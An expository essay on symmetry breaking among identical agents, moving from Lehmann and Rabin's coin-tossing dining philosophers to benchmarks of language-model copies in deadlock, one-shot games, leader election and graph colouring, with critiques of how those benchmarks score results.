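Daniel Lehmann and Michael Rabin studied identical philosophers in *On the Advantages of Free Choice* (1981). They proved that no deterministic program works if all the philosophers run it and no central program or shared memory helps them. The proof resembles Angluin's. If the philosophers take their steps in turn, round after round, they are all in the same state at the end of every round, so if one of them were eating, all five would be, and there are not enough forks. Lehmann and Rabin then gave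 a solution with coins. A hungry philosopher

1. tosses a fair coin to choose the left or the right fork,
2. waits until that fork is free and picks it up,
3. takes the other fork and eats if it is free, and otherwise puts the first fork down and tosses again.

If any philosopher is hungry, then with probability 1 some philosopher eventually eats, whatever order they act in. One philosopher may still go hungry while the neighbours eat repeatedly, and Lehmann and Rabin gave a longer program that prevents this.

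*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tests copies of a language model on the dining philosophers problem. At each of 30 steps, every copy grabs a fork, releases what it holds or waits, and a copy that gets both forks eats and puts them back. With the default prompt and no messages, Gemini 2.5 Flash deadlocked in 90 per cent of episodes, Llama 4 Maverick in 77, Grok 4.1 in 70, Claude Opus 4.5 in 55 and GPT-5.2 in 25. As with the eight targets, the models did worse than a program that acted at random, which deadlocked in 13 per cent, although with 20 to 30 episodes each, the difference for GPT-5.2 could be due to chance.

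The benchmark counts an episode as a deadlock as soon as every philosopher holds exactly one fork, even though they could still put the forks down. If the five philosophers followed Lehmann and Rabin's algorithm in step with each other, their coins would all agree one time in sixteen, and each would hold one fork after the first move. They would then escape from that state, but the benchmark would still record a deadlock.

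Hasan and BusiReddyGari then changed the rules around Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that had failed most often:

| Change | Episodes with deadlock, per cent | Meals per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 0.15 |
| One round of messages before each move | 87 | 0.14 |
| Three rounds of messages before each move | 0 | 0.56 |
| Instruction to predict the neighbours | 5 | 0.59 |
| Instruction to wait a turn or two now and then | 0 | 0.28 |
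| Even numbers take the right fork first, odd numbers the left | 0 | 0.73 |
| Ten philosophers instead of five | 10 | 1.11 |

Irregular waiting is closest to Lehmann and Rabin's idea, since it uses chance to stop everyone moving together. It removed the deadlocks but greatly reduced the number of meals. The rule about even and odd numbers, which uses the numbers as identifiers, reduced meals least. Two neighbours, such as philosophers 0 and 1, reach for the same fork first, so one of them gets no fork, and the state in which everybody holds one fork cannot occur. With only 20 episodes for each instruction, the true deadlock rate could still be as high as 16 per cent when no deadlocks were observed.

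Independent choices would produce a drop similar to the measured one, in which the deadlock rate fell from 90 per cent with five philosophers to 10 per cent with ten. Suppose that at each step there is about a 7 per cent chance that all five philosophers end up with one fork each. Over 30 steps, 90 per cent of episodes would then reach a deadlock. With ten philosophers, twice as many have to make matching choices, which squares the chance to about half a per cent per step, or 15 per cent per episode. This is only a rough account, since the same calculation for Llama 4 Maverick gives 7 per cent and the measured figure was 17.

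The agents at Hasan and BusiReddyGari's dining-philosophers table, which they call symmetric, were not quite interchangeable. Each prompt contained the philosopher's name, and if two philosophers grabbed the same fork, the one with the lower number got it. Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly made little use of its name until the prompt gave it a rule. Identical copies at temperature 0 would send identical messages in every round, so three rounds of messages can help only because names or sampling make the messages differ.

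When the philosophers acted one at a time and saw the earlier moves, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick never deadlocked. Taking turns does not by itself prevent deadlock, since philosophers who each take the left fork in turn still end up with one fork each. With turns, Grok 4.1 failed in 25 per cent of episodes and Claude Opus 4.5 in 60 per cent, mostly because their copies kept waiting until time ran out.

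### Games for one move

*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests the most recent models. Two copies of a model play a game once without exchanging messages, and each is told that its opponent is the same model. The game has two to ten actions, and each copy reports a probability for each action. The paper compares the result with a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only its own strategy. A score of 0 means that the pair earned as much as in the worst equilibrium in which both copies use the same strategy. The best possible result scores 1 and the worst scores −1.

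Several open models did worst in the games where the players have to choose different actions. Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 4B all scored below −0.5 in these games, but above 0 in the games where the players had to match. In the version with two actions, if both copies report the same probabilities, a score of −0.5 means each puts about 85 per cent on the same action. They would have scored 0 by giving each action 50 per cent. The models could state any distribution, so this failure doesn't come from the way a program samples words.

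The scores of the two strongest models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, are puzzling for the opposite reason, because they are too high. Suppose players earn 1 for choosing different actions and 0 otherwise. By the sampling bound, interchangeable players do best by choosing each action with equal probability. This is also the equilibrium, so they can't score above 0. But GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1.00 in four of the seven types of game. These four must include the games that require different actions, because its lower scores were all in the other three types.

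Something must therefore have distinguished the players. Sinishaw and colleagues write that they query the copies "as Players 1 and 2", but also that no player index was available to break the tie, and they do not print the prompts. A player number would be enough, since Player 1 could take the first action and Player 2 the second. Unequal payoffs would also be enough, because each copy could tell from the payoff table which player it was. In at least one of their games, both players want to match, but one earns 3 and the other 2 when both choose A. The high scores are good evidence that the two strongest models can use such a difference, but not that identical players can beat the sampling bound.

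Unequal payoffs can also hurt a team. In games that reward matching but favour a different action for each player, Gemma 4 e4B scored −0.88, as we would expect if each copy chose the action that favoured it.

The studies with targets, rings and forks used older or smaller models than Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026) and GPT-5.6 Luna (July 2026). Sinishaw and colleagues left both models out of their games between teams of two or three agents because of the cost, and most of the open models in those games scored below equilibrium once each agent had three actions. A stronger model may learn to randomise evenly or to use a label without help, but the sampling bound would still apply whenever its copies have identical prompts.

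### Agents with names

*AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) gives teams of language models two classic tests of symmetry breaking, leader election and colouring. The teams are networks of 4, 8 or 16 agents, in which each agent can write only to its neighbours. The system prompt gives every agent a unique name, so no two agents are interchangeable. A team could elect the agent whose name comes first in the alphabet. The election allows enough rounds of messages for every name to cross the network and an answer to come back.

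Even so, the results varied widely. The table gives the share of networks that a team solved completely, for some of the ten models:

| Model | Leader election | Colouring | Agreeing on one value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.86 | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.00 | 0.39 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.99 |

None of the failures are evidence of the symmetry limit, because the agents' names remove that limit. Agreement was the easiest task for nearly every model, as in the other experiments. Colouring was harder than electing a leader, although it needs only local information. One likely reason is that the agents run out of rounds. If they choose colours in alphabetical order, each agent has to wait for all its neighbours with earlier names, who may be waiting for theirs. In a network of 16 agents, this chain can be longer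 than the six rounds they have.

The transcripts show other causes. Some teams settled on a plan too late to carry it out, and some agents followed a plan without telling their neighbours about it. Agents also tended to believe what their neighbours told them. In one network of four agents, all linked to one another, three had correctly worked out the layout. In the last round, the fourth wrote that only its own links existed, and two of the others changed their answers to match.

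One team invented a version of Itai and Rodeh's drawing of lots. In a colouring task with eight agents, a copy of o4-mini named Henry chose the number 42 as its priority and asked its neighbours for theirs. Henry had not explained what the number was for, but they understood and answered with numbers such as 1, 7 and 43. Two agents chose 17. Their names could have settled the tie, but the plan failed because some agents chose their colours without waiting for their turn.

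If the difficulty lies in agreeing on a procedure, giving agents part of a known procedure should help. *Symbolic Guidance for LLM Agents in Distributed Multiagent Coordination* (Rachmut, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on fifteen networks of 16 agents, using the code from AgentsNet. The agents received different parts of a standard algorithm in which each agent proposes a colour at random and yields to neighbours with higher priority. Error was measured as the logarithm of one plus the squared number of conflicting links. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on colouring, it was 1.99 without help, 0.34 with code for the small steps of the algorithm and 0.76 with the complete algorithm. Very roughly, that is two or three conflicting links without help and fewer than one with the small steps.

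The complete algorithm, with every tie-breaking rule, helped less than part of it did, and on the pairing task it made Gemini 2.5 Flash perform worse than no help at all. When Rachmut and colleagues ran the same algorithm as an ordinary program, it solved every network in colouring, pairing and a third task of the same difficulty. When a known algorithm can break a tie, it is safer to have a program run it and put the result in the prompt of each copy of the model.
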